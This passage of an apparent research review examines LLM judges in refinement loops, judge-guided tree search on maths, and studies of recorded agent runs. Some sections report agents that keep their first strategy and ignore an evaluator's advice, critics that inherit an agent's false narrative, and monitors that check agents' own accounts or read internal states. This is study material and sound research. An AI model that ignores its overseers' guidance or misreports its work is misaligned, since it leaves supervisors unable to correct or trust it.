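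The generator, a small model called Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B, answered 242 of 300 questions correctly. Another 55 queries ran but gave wrong results, and 3 failed to run. Zhu and colleagues gave the same 297 results, from the queries that ran, to three judges. The plain judge received the question, the query and the first rows of the result. The second also received the relevant entries from the agency's data dictionary, which defines each column. The third had to work through a checklist and link its verdicts to evidence.

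| Judge | Right answers approved (of 242) | Wrong answers approved (of 55) | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 225 | 33 (60.0%) | 12.8% |
| With data dictionary | 228 | 31 (56.4%) | 12.0% |
| Checklist | 239 | 51 (92.7%) | 17.6% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The 60% here is a different kind of percentage from the 58% in the building study. Most of the plain judge's approvals were right because most of the answers were right. Without any judge, 18.5% of the answers that ran were wrong. Answers approved by the plain judge were about a third less likely to be wrong than that, while those approved by the checklist judge were barely less likely to be wrong.

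The checklist was longer and looked more careful than the simple check, but it worked worse. Zhu and colleagues don't claim to know why it made the judge so lenient. Perhaps a model usually finds some evidence for each item when it is required to.

### From rejection to repair

After a judge rejects a wrong answer, the generator still has to produce a better one, so Zhu and colleagues ran the full loop on all 300 questions, with up to three rounds each. They tested most of the judges above, plus a version that gave the generator more evidence, such as the shape of the failed result and the queries it had already tried.

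| Loop | Accuracy | Repairs | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 80.7% | – | – |
| Plain judge | 80.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Plain judge, fixed rules and voting among five queries | 75.0% | 6 | 23 |
| Judge with data dictionary | 83.0% | 8 | 1 |
| Judge with data dictionary, more evidence for the generator | 83.7% | 10 | 1 |

The dictionary quadrupled the number of repairs, although in the replay it had helped the judge catch only two more errors. Better detection can't account for most of that improvement, which more likely came from the judge's comments becoming more useful. A generator can fix its query if it is told that BIKEFLAG means bicycles, but it may not find the error if told only that something is wrong.

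False rejections did little harm by comparison. The plain judge rejected 17 right answers in the replay, but the full loop turned only 2 right answers into wrong ones. If the judge rejected roughly the same answers in both tests, the generator usually arrived at the right answer again. The version with voting was the exception, turning 23 right answers into wrong ones. It changed several things, including how the generator picked its queries, so the judge may not have caused these errors.

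Zhu and colleagues designed the two successful versions after studying the failures of the first ones, then tested them on the same questions. The gains over having no judge are statistically significant but need confirmation on new questions. There was also no gain in the hardest category, comparison questions, such as whether fatal crashes rose or fell between two years. The generator answered only 13 of these 30 questions correctly. The loop with the most evidence corrected none of the 17 wrong answers and made one of the 13 right answers wrong.

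### Weak and strong generators need different judges

A judge in a refinement loop decides when to stop and explains what to change. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) separated these two jobs. Its loop edits diagrams written in TikZ, a language that describes drawings in code. An instruction might be to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark, which can be hard because the code may not label which lines draw the teeth. The judge scores each attempt and comments on it, and the loop stops at a perfect score or after five attempts. Eight people independently rated the resulting images.

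The researchers ran 100 edits, three times each, with 20 pairings of generator and judge. The generator was either Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3-VL 30B, a weaker open model. Besides ordinary judges, they included two artificial ones. The first rejected everything with the same sentence: "The customization is not applied, please apply it." The second gave no comments, only a score based on comparing each image with images that the human raters had marked as perfect.

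Qwen got 20 to 24 edits perfect on its first attempt. With comments from Gemini, it reached 33 to 36 in the best pairings. The fixed sentence telling Qwen to try again helped about as much as Qwen's own comments. The precise score without comments also helped very little.

Accurate stopping mattered more for Gemini. It got about 75 edits perfect on its first attempt and only a few more when it judged itself. The fixed sentence made its results worse because Gemini had to keep revising edits that were already right. With the precise score, it got up to 85 perfect. That score depends on knowing the correct answer, so it couldn't be used on a new task, but the result shows that Gemini could fix a fair number of its mistakes if the loop stopped at the right moment.

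Ordinary judges stopped too early. Full marks ended work on a diagram, but when Qwen judged its own edits from the images, only 32% of those it gave full marks were perfect. When Gemini judged Qwen's edits in the same way, 67% were. Raters counted an edit as perfect only if they found the instruction "perfectly applied", so some of the flawed diagrams may have been good enough for ordinary use. But the judges were consistently lenient, and engineers who build software with such loops report the same problem.

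As in the crash study, more elaborate judges didn't help. One judge broke each instruction into a list of properties and checked them separately. It gave fewer perfect scores than a simple judge but was no more accurate overall. The checklist in the crash study had instead led to more approvals.

Reux and colleagues also examined 138 revisions by hand to see why so many left the diagram no better. Sometimes the comments were wrong, because the judge described something that wasn't in the image or misread the instruction. Other comments were correct but too vague to act on, or were about the drawing in general instead of what the instruction asked for. Qwen often changed only the formatting of the code or ignored the comments. The revisions that led to a perfect diagram followed comments that located every fault and explained how to correct it.

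### Approval that ends the work and approval that feeds it

A false approval can do harm by ending work on a final product that another round might have fixed, or by passing a mistake to a later stage that builds on it. In their main results, all three 2026 studies measure the first harm, because they check a final building, query result or diagram that no later stage builds on.

Stopping early does harm only if another round would have helped. In the crash study, the plain judge approved 33 wrong answers and rejected 22 others, of which the loop repaired about 2. At that rate, rejecting the other 33 as well would have led to only about 3 more repairs. With the data dictionary, the loop repaired about a third of the errors that the judge caught, so another round might have fixed about 10 of the 31 that it missed. Both estimates are probably too high, because errors that a judge misses tend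 to be harder to fix. When the generator couldn't have corrected a mistake anyway, a false approval does little harm, and the mistake persists because of inability rather than entrenchment.

The building study's search for a column size contains a small version of the second harm. The program looks for the thinnest columns that comply. When a size passes, the program discards all larger sizes, and when a size fails, it discards that size and all smaller ones. Suppose a building needs columns at least 1.2 metres wide, but the judge approves 1.0 metres. The program then tries only sizes up to 1.0 metres, all of which are too thin. One false acceptance has removed every right answer from that round of the search, much like false pruning in a tree search. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

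The crash system also has a later model that explains the query result in plain language. In one case, a user asked for the number of pedestrian crashes in each season, but the query returned monthly counts. The explanation didn't mention the mismatch, gave a total of 544 crashes when the correct total was 535, and named February as the lowest month, although January was lower. The monthly grouping gave the model more numbers to add and compare, but the model might have made similar mistakes with seasonal counts.

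To test the second harm properly, researchers would give the later stage the same wrong result twice, once marked as approved and once unmarked, along with a correct result for comparison. They would then count how often the later stage detected the error and how many new errors it added.

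## Measurements of tree search guided by imperfect scores

Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the task is to find the original price. The right method is to divide 40 by 0.8, which gives $50. A common mistake is to add back 20% of $40, which gives $48. A generator writes eight opening steps, and a judge scores each one between 0 and 1:

| Opening | Scores |
|---|---|
| Add back 20% of $40 (wrong) | 0.91, 0.88, 0.70, 0.64, 0.52 |
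| Divide $40 by 0.8 (right) | 0.86, 0.79, 0.75 |

On average, this judge scores the right openings higher than the wrong ones, 0.80 against 0.73. But a beam search that keeps the best two will keep the openings that scored 0.91 and 0.88, which are both wrong. It then writes four continuations of each. All eight new candidates work out that 20% of $40 is $8 and that 40 + 8 = 48. This arithmetic is correct, so the judge is unlikely to mark it down. Even a perfect ranking would not help at this point, because all eight solutions are wrong and the search only compares candidates with each other, with no rule for rejecting them all. The search can now succeed only if the generator switches to a different method partway through a solution.

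With three right openings in eight, two independently written solutions would have a 61% chance of including at least one right opening. The search also ends with two solutions, but both are wrong. On other problems, the judge would rank a right opening first and the search would do better than independent attempts. Whether the search helps overall depends on which effect is larger in practice.

### Search compared with repeated sampling

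Yu and colleagues measured this with two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). They built two kinds of scorer from the same models. The outcome scorer, trained on whole solutions labelled only by their final answer, estimates the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. The step scorer, trained on labels for individual steps, predicts whether a step is correct.

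The alternative was repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently and uses no judge. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. These are the differences in coverage for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points, where a plus sign means that the search did better:

| Level | Outcome scorer, 1 solution | Outcome scorer, 32 solutions | Step scorer, 1 solution | Step scorer, 32 solutions |
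|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

On every level, the search was ahead of repeated sampling at one solution and behind it at 32. With the outcome scorer on MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search at four solutions. With the step scorer on GSM8K, the search led by over 20 points at one solution but was behind at 16 solutions.

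These comparisons count finished solutions, not the text generated to reach them. The search wrote eight candidates at every step for each partial solution it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling. This makes its early lead less impressive and its later deficit more serious.

The last two rows cover problems at a difficulty level that Yu and colleagues left out of training. The search's deficit at 32 solutions grew by 6.5 and 8.9 points with the outcome scorer, but only by 2.3 and 1.3 points with the step scorer. The generators had not trained on that level either, so the scorer may not be the only cause. The step scorer's generally worse results may be due to its training labels, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy and incomplete.

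### How the search lost the right paths

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined every step of searches that used the outcome scorer and kept 8 of 64 candidates. They attributed a failure to the generator if it wrote no workable candidate at some step, and to selection if there were workable candidates but the search kept none. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and problems.

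You can't tell from a partial solution alone whether it can still reach the right answer, so the researchers had the generator complete each candidate several times, 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They counted a candidate as valid if any of these completions, called rollouts, reached the right answer. This method misses some workable candidates. A candidate whose rollouts succeed 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of failing all 16 and an 81% chance of failing all 4. A rollout can also reach the right answer by luck, so a bad candidate can be counted as valid.

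The method can also count a step as a selection failure when no judge could have chosen better. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same 1% chance of success. On MATH, the 56 discarded candidates get 896 rollouts, so at least one of those candidates will almost certainly look valid. The eight kept candidates get only 128 rollouts, so there is a 28% chance that none of them succeeds and the step is labeled a selection failure. Such cases are most likely where valid candidates are rare, which is also where Yu and colleagues found that selection failed most often. The 77% to 89% figure therefore probably overstates how many failures a better judge could have prevented. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with repeated sampling, which doesn't use these labels.

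### Why more candidates may not help

When Yu and colleagues kept eight partial solutions and raised the number of candidates, coverage stayed flat or fell, even though generating more candidates should give a search more right ones to choose from.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows that tree search favours work that the judge overrates, as does a refinement loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft. Suppose the judge's scores contain random noise, and right openings score two standard deviations higher than wrong ones on average. A single right opening will outscore one wrong opening 92% of the time, all of 7 wrong openings 71% of the time, and all of 63 only 38% of the time. A weak generator, which writes few right openings, therefore needs a better judge. The risk also returns at every step,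 as in the survival formula for 3-SAT.

The flat or falling coverage is easier to explain if the judge overrates a whole approach than if its scores are only randomly noisy. With random noise alone, more candidates should help, because a generator that writes eight times as many openings should also write about eight times as many right ones. A right opening gets the top score 93% of the time with 8 right and 56 wrong, up from 71% with 1 right and 7 wrong. But if the judge overrates an approach, every extra candidate that takes it can fill another of the places the search keeps.

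Scoring each candidate repeatedly won't fix errors like that. *PAC-CF* (2026) averaged 16 independent scores per candidate. At points the paper calls "conflict frontiers", the best continuation still ranked 5.11 on average, so a search that kept the top four would often have dropped it.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to avoid keeping candidates that are too similar. For a set $S$ of candidates with scores $s_i$, the search maximises

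$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for very different ones, and $B$ reflects how far to distrust the scores. In the shirt example, treat openings with the same method as identical and the two methods as completely different, and let $B$ be 0.1. The two highest-scoring openings, both wrong, are then worth $1.79 - 0.2 = 1.59$. The best wrong opening and the best right one are worth $1.77 - 0.14 = 1.63$, so the search keeps one of each.

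In tests on 500 MATH problems, at the larger of two budgets, this raised the share of correct final answers from 76.6% to 78.8% for one small generator and from 66.4% to 70.2% for another. It can only help if the generator offers real alternatives. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that research agents often write nearly the same program repeatedly, so the tree has many branches but few distinct programs.

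### Drawing candidates instead of ranking them

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the judge. One was to draw candidates at random, with better chances for higher scores. The share of selection steps that kept a valid candidate rose by at most 2.0 points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH, but by up to 11.8 on the unfamiliar levels.

One of Yu and colleagues' settings made the draw almost random. If scores run from 0 to 1, a candidate with the highest score was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with the lowest. Yet this setting gave the largest gain on MATH, where eight candidates drawn this way included a valid one more often than the judge's top eight did. This fits the idea that the top candidates often share a mistake. It doesn't show that random selection would solve more problems, because they tested single steps and did not rerun the whole search.

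Their other remedy was to finish each candidate once and have the same judge score the finished solution. Using only this score gave gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. Mixing it equally with the original score helped less, and slightly hurt performance on MATH. The judge seems more reliable on finished solutions, but this method requires generating 64 of them at every step.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) based the search in *Rollout Roulette* on a statistical method called particle filtering. At each step, the search scores its partial solutions and draws the same number again with replacement, weighted by score. High-scoring solutions tend to appear several times and low-scoring ones tend to disappear. The generator then adds one step to each solution drawn.

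In the shirt example, the scores of the right openings add up to 2.40 out of 6.05, so each draw picks a right opening about 40% of the time. Eight draws include at least one right opening 98% of the time, whereas keeping the top two never does. Both methods have eight partial solutions in the next round. (Puri and colleagues weight by the exponential of the score, which makes almost no difference here.)

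Weighted draws are also less sensitive to small errors. If the judge had given the best right opening 0.89 instead of 0.86, the top-two rule would have kept it instead of eliminating it, while its chance in each weighted draw would have risen only from 14.2% to 14.6%. However, when the judge's ranking is correct, more effort goes to bad candidates with weighted draws than with the top-two rule.

With a budget of 64 solutions, Puri and colleagues' method got the right final answer on 59.6% to 87.0% of 500 MATH problems, depending on the generator. That was 1.6 to 8.7 percentage points better than a method that runs several separate beam searches. They did not test ordinary beam search, so the results don't isolate the effect of drawing instead of ranking.

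Weighted draws can still settle on one approach too early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes this to overconfident judges and finds that a weaker judge is more overconfident. Particle filtering also cannot recover an approach once it has dropped every copy. VGB, the method from Rohatgi and colleagues, can recover one by backtracking.

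### Stronger models, better judges and agents

Later mathematics studies mostly measure the final answer, not coverage. They usually compare tree search with best-of-N, which writes N complete solutions and returns the one the judge scores highest. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a stronger 7B generator and its matching judge on 23 sets of problems. Beam search wrote much more text than best-of-8 but got 71.9% right, compared with 72.7% for best-of-8, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge's scores also correlated less with correctness earlier in a solution, at 0.37 ten steps before the end compared with about 0.5 near the end.

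The reversal doesn't clearly appear in final answers. Joo and Klabjan compared beam search with best-of-N on eight pairings of generator and benchmark. With a budget of 16, beam search won once and lost six times. With a budget of 64, it won four times and lost three. Best-of-N also relies on the judge, so it too can fail to benefit from a larger set of solutions.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, and found that wider beams left accuracy flat or lowered it. But the search ranked candidates by the generator's own probabilities, so this result is little evidence about search guided by a separate judge.

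Search does better when its scores come from real measurements. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and the system ran the proposals and measured the results. Search guided by these results beat best-of-N at equal budgets of up to 240 proposals. Without such measurements, the results are mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to judge open-ended answers. Beam search improved with larger budgets, but one generator still did worse on science questions with beam search than when it answered directly.

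Agents often can't use ordinary tree search, because a program can't reliably save and restore a computer with all its running processes. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues therefore had a trained judge choose among proposed actions before the agent carried one out (*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, 2025). On 50 software repair tasks, this raised the success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%. Choosing among ten complete runs instead gave 37.6%, and combining both methods gave 44.1%. A poor choice may matter less here than in a mathematics search, because an agent can often revise a bad edit.

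Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, used judges that were stronger than the agents they guided. On 89 command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for one agent and from 73.3% to 77.9% for another. Coverage also improved for up to four attempts. This is the best evidence that a strong judge can avoid the reversal, but the gains required 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens, and the researchers did not compare them with the gains from independent attempts using the same number of tokens. Four attempts may also be too few to reveal a reversal, because one of Yu and colleagues' searches kept its lead for longer than that.

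Strong models still misjudge many steps. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to label 3,000 proposed agent steps as critical, exploratory or noisy (unlikely to help). The best model scored 59.9% on macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. The reference labels came from a model with access to each run's outcome, so some steps may have been impossible to label correctly in advance.

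None of these studies uses a frontier model to repeat the comparison of coverage at 32 solutions, so the evidence for the original reversal comes from two 7B generators that are now old. The later mathematics results do support the narrower point that judging unfinished solutions often adds little to judging finished ones.

### Coverage and the answer a user receives

If an exact check, such as a proof checker, can identify the right solution, coverage equals the share of problems solved. Otherwise, a selection method has to pick one of the finished solutions, and it can pick a wrong one. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, at least one of eight solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, 7 percentage points more than best-of-8 got right.

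Random guessing can also produce high coverage. On a question with four options, 32 random guesses will include the right one 99.99% of the time, which doesn't help someone who needs a single answer.

A search with lower coverage can therefore still give better answers. Suppose repeated sampling and a search each produce 32 solutions to each of ten problems. Repeated sampling gets one solution right on nine of the problems, while the search gets all 32 right on seven and none right on the other three. Repeated sampling has higher coverage, but picking one of its solutions at random would solve only about 3% of the problems, compared with 70% for the search. On at least two of the problems, though, only repeated sampling produces a right solution that a better final judge could pick.

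## Studies of recorded agent runs

An agent's log contains every search, command and message from a run. Researchers can collect thousands of these logs, label the decisions in them and count how often agents revise their early choices. Unlike experiments that use planted errors or short questions, this method covers mistakes the agents made themselves, in runs that can last for hours.

A low count of changes doesn't show that the agents were wrong to keep their choices. An agent with the best plan and one with a hopeless plan may both keep their plans for ten steps, and their logs will show the same number of changes. To find out whether a change would have helped, someone has to go back and try it.

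*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight scientific fields. In 71% of the records the agent never updated a belief, and in 68% it collected a result and carried on without using it. In only 26% did contrary evidence lead the agent to revise a belief at least once.

These are shares of all records, including those where the agent's first belief was right. Agents ignored results most often (82%) in tasks with a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, and less often (60%) when they had to work out something hidden, such as which ions a sample contained. They also did better on the procedural tasks, so ignoring a result can't always have done much harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, assigned the labels.

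Models can also mark the wrong step as the mistake. Shen and colleagues had four strong models read 47 failed coding runs and mark the first mistake in each. They then restarted the agent repeatedly from just before and just after the marked steps. For 107 of the 162 labels, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. The test could miss a small drop, since some points had as few as 16 restarts. Still, only 7 labels marked the step where the chance fell most. Two of the labelling models also reported mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs.

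The biggest fall in the chance of success usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and often at an unremarkable step. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before a file search that turned it towards the wrong part of the code, and in none of 32 from just after. In most of the failed runs, though, no step accounted for as much as half of the loss, so there may be no single decisive mistake to label.

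### Agents that rarely change strategy

In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the early choices of agents that train other models. They analysed 1,338 runs of a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model's score on a test of a subject such as school mathematics or programming.

They split each training experiment into a strategy and its execution. The strategy is the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages. Everything else counts as execution, including bug fixes, data formats and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

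Let $V^*(s)$ be the best score that strategy $s$ can reach with any execution, and $V^*$ the best score that any strategy can reach. If an agent keeps its first strategy $s_1$ and ends with a score of $V$, its shortfall is

$$V^* - V = \big(V^* - V^*(s_1)\big) + \big(V^*(s_1) - V\big).$$

Suppose the best possible score is 80, the first strategy can reach at most 60, and the agent has reached 55. Executing that strategy better can add up to 5 points, but only a new strategy can add the other 20. In practice nobody knows either maximum, so the logs show the agent's score and whether it changed strategy, but not how many points it lost by keeping the first one.

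The agents were competent at execution, and their average scores beat the untrained model's on all seven tests, but they seemed to choose their strategies out of habit. Where the researchers could identify the first strategy, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began 71.9% of its runs with full supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model to imitate example answers. OpenAI's Codex CLI began 89.5% of such runs with a version that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model. The same difference appeared for every combination of test and starting model, so the default depended more on the agent than on the task.

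After training began, the agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%) from one training experiment to the next. They changed the algorithm in 35 of these, the data source in 38 and the training stages in one. The true rate is probably a little higher, because Lim and colleagues could compare data sources in only 1,401 of the transitions. If the source changed as often in the rest, the overall rate would be about 3.7%.

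The few real changes of algorithm had mixed results. Agents switched 35 times across 16 runs, and 15 of those switches went back to supervised fine-tuning. Lim and colleagues describe five cases in detail. One agent raised its model's win rate on a writing test from about 8% to 16.7%. Another agent's model got worse on an outside measure. In the other three cases, the gains were small enough to be noise, such as one extra problem solved out of 30.

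Search agents may behave similarly. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million real search requests, found that agents often kept making small edits to a query when they could have broadened it and planned again. In sessions where agents were looking for facts, about a third of their moves nearly repeated the previous query.

### Advice that agents did not take

Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what would make an agent change its strategy. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent because newer models gave more variable results or trained on the test data.

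A lack of experience was one possible obstacle, so the researchers gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of practical tips, and an evaluator that examined each trained model on request and suggested what to do next. With this help, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's own finished version, compared with 48.6% without it.

The researchers traced the evaluator's suggestions in one run for each of three tests. The agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy, and its strategy stayed the same. On HumanEval, a programming test, 11 of the evaluator's 14 reports recommended reinforcement learning, which would reward the model for code that works. One report read "ABANDON FURTHER SFT" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and trained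 14 variants with supervised fine-tuning.

The count of 0 out of 21 overstates the evidence. It counts a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeats it, so the 11 refusals on HumanEval are mostly one refusal repeated, and all 21 come from three runs. Suggestions about execution also take less work to follow.

The evaluator was the same model as the agent. As evaluator, it recommended a change that it did not make as agent, so the agent's failure to switch is hard to attribute to the model not knowing about the alternative. One important difference between the roles is that only the agent had to use its own training time on an idea that might fail.

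Next, a human reviewed the agent's plan before training began. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, the agent proposed supervised fine-tuning, and the reviewer asked it to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. The agent carried out the new plan competently and dropped a preliminary stage that it found unnecessary. The review had changed the agent's strategy, but the agent then stuck to the new one just as firmly. The runs reached their best scores early, and most later attempts scored zero. The agent kept adjusting the same settings, repeated attempts already listed as failures in its journal, and never went back to its best model.

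### One instruction in the middle of a run

Lim and colleagues tested switching strategies partway through a run. For each test, they took one completed run, went back to a point in the middle, and continued from there with an instruction to switch to a particular strategy. This forked run had the same trained model, hardware and remaining time as the original, so they could compare it with what the agent had done without intervention. In another fork from the same point, they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative.

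The last column below gives the average for three other runs that had the same setup and no human instruction.

| Test | Agent left alone | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch | Average of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.76% | 48.0% | 65.20% | 77.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | about 1.7 of 30 |

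(The AIME average follows from the paper's overall average.)

Telling the agent to switch led to a better score every time than letting it continue on its own, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When only asked to reconsider, the agent kept supervised fine-tuning in all three cases. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents lack "the decision to reopen a committed strategy and try another one".

But each test had only one fork of each kind, and chance can make a large difference. On HumanEval, two continuations from the same point that both kept supervised fine-tuning scored 20.3 points apart, almost twice the 10.8-point gain from switching. The GSM8K result is more convincing because the two continuations without a switch scored almost the same, and the one with a switch beat both by about 17 points.

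The last column of the table shows that the GSM8K and HumanEval runs the researchers forked were worse than usual for this agent. Telling it to switch brought its HumanEval score up to the average of the other runs, which had no such instruction, and its GSM8K score was still well below average. The forks are good evidence that an instruction can rescue a run that is going badly, but they don't show that it would improve a typical one.

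Lim and colleagues also chose the fork points and the new strategies after they had seen how the original runs ended, so the instruction gave the agent useful information as well as making the decision for it. A fork that told the agent to pick any different strategy would help to separate these two effects. Repeating each fork many times, as Shen and colleagues did with coding agents, would also help, though each repetition here could take hours of training on four processors.

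### Rules that keep only improvements

Lock-in can also come from the rules an agent works under. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks as it designed an image-recognition network. After each of roughly 100 experiments, the agent kept the change if it beat the best result so far and undid it otherwise.

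This is greedy hill-climbing, a search that accepts only changes that raise the score. Suppose two changes would each lower the score by 1 point on their own but together would raise it by 5. The agent tests one change at a time, so it rejects both and never finds the combination. The judge can score every experiment accurately and still discard a line of work that would have succeeded.

One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard image test. Dozens of later experiments brought little improvement until the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and let it make larger changes to the code. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the keep-or-undo rule, and the rest to the agent's reluctance to try bold ideas after earlier ones failed and its attachment to familiar papers. This seems plausible, but they did not run the agent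 without the rule for comparison, and progress resumed after they changed several things at once.

An agent's starting point also affects its final result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an agent write instructions for a judge that decides whether other agents have completed tasks on websites. They measured the judge's agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the agent started from blank instructions, it made small, cautious edits and agreement levelled off at about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for a human expert's instructions. The same agent improved on the expert's instructions when it started from them.

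The system automatically undid any edit that raised the judge's false acceptance rate, so the agent couldn't build on edits that made the judge worse at first but might have led to improvements later. The agent may also have lacked the expert's ideas, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold made little difference to how well their scientific agents performed. It accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in their statistical model, compared with 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability. However, they tested only two general-purpose scaffolds, so a strict rule about what to keep could still have a large effect.

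### Explanations that critics inherit

An agent's wrong choice is harder to correct when it comes with a convincing explanation. *Let It Go* (ICML 2026) uses the term "narrative lock-in" for an agent's tendency to mistake a fluent, self-consistent explanation for established fact. The explanation becomes part of the agent's working state and affects how the agent interprets new evidence and what it does next. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk, that an agent may read new evidence as support for its first hypothesis rather than as a test of it.

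According to *Let It Go*, user corrections, separate critics and prompts to reflect often fail because they may inherit the same false premise. For instance, a critic that saw only the snooker agent's summary and frame scores could have approved the total without questioning the choice of match. It would have needed the original clues to catch the error.

The paper's experiments were designed to trigger narrative lock-in in eight kinds of task with four models, so they can show that the problem is reproducible but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The paper also proposes an oversight system called Nexus, which keeps its own record of what the agent did and checks the agent's claims against the evidence, so a supervisor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The paper reports that Nexus helped agents recover but describes the results as preliminary.

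### Signs of settling inside the model

The text of a log may not show when an agent settled on something. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* looks for signs in the model's internal activity instead. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 open model, answer 100 questions by searching for information, ten times each. At the fourth step of every run, they recorded the model's internal state as a long list of numbers. For each question, they then calculated how similar these states were, on average, across the ten runs:

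$$\text{Sim} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the state in run $i$, $n$ is the number of runs, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The paper calls high similarity "representational commitment".

When a question's runs had more similar states at step four, the runs were also closer in length. The correlation between similarity and the spread in length was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation in spread. On another set of questions, the correlation was −0.83. With only three partial runs per question, a monitor could tell questions with stable behaviour from those with variable behaviour fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

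Overlap in what the runs had read explains much of this. Runs that found the same documents had similar internal states and behaved similarly. This overlap predicted their behaviour better than their internal states did, and controlling for it removed almost all of the relationship between internal states and behaviour. That relationship was also absent on hard questions.

Similarity was a poor indicator of whether the model was right. It averaged 0.903 on questions the model usually answered correctly and 0.932 on questions where it usually repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Runs were 28% less variable with an instruction to commit to one line of reasoning than with neutral text of the same length, but the answers were no more accurate.

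The study compares different runs at the same step, so it doesn't track whether the preferred answer changes within a single run. All ten runs could have similar states at step four and then switch from their first answer at step six, and the measure would still show strong commitment at step four. To detect the switch, researchers have to follow the preferred answer within one run.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured when a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model settled on each move in a simple game. The model had to move through a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in its reasoning about each move, the researchers made it choose a direction immediately, which revealed its current preference. They counted the model as settled from the point after which that preference no longer changed.

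Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before settling, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. Only 37.0% settled before the model first mentioned a direction as a possible move. In the rest, the preference was still changing after that point, so the model usually wasn't just defending a choice it had already made.

The model's preference nearly always settled before it wrote down a conclusion. Among decisions with a clear written conclusion, the median gap was 523 tokens. Researchers who date a commitment from a log's text will therefore tend to date it too late.

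A settled preference could still be easy to overturn. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence declaring that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched its preference to that move. It did so in 62.5% of the cases where it had given its eventual choice a probability of at least 95%. The inserted sentence gave no evidence, so the result shows more about how easily text can sway the model than about how well it corrects itself.

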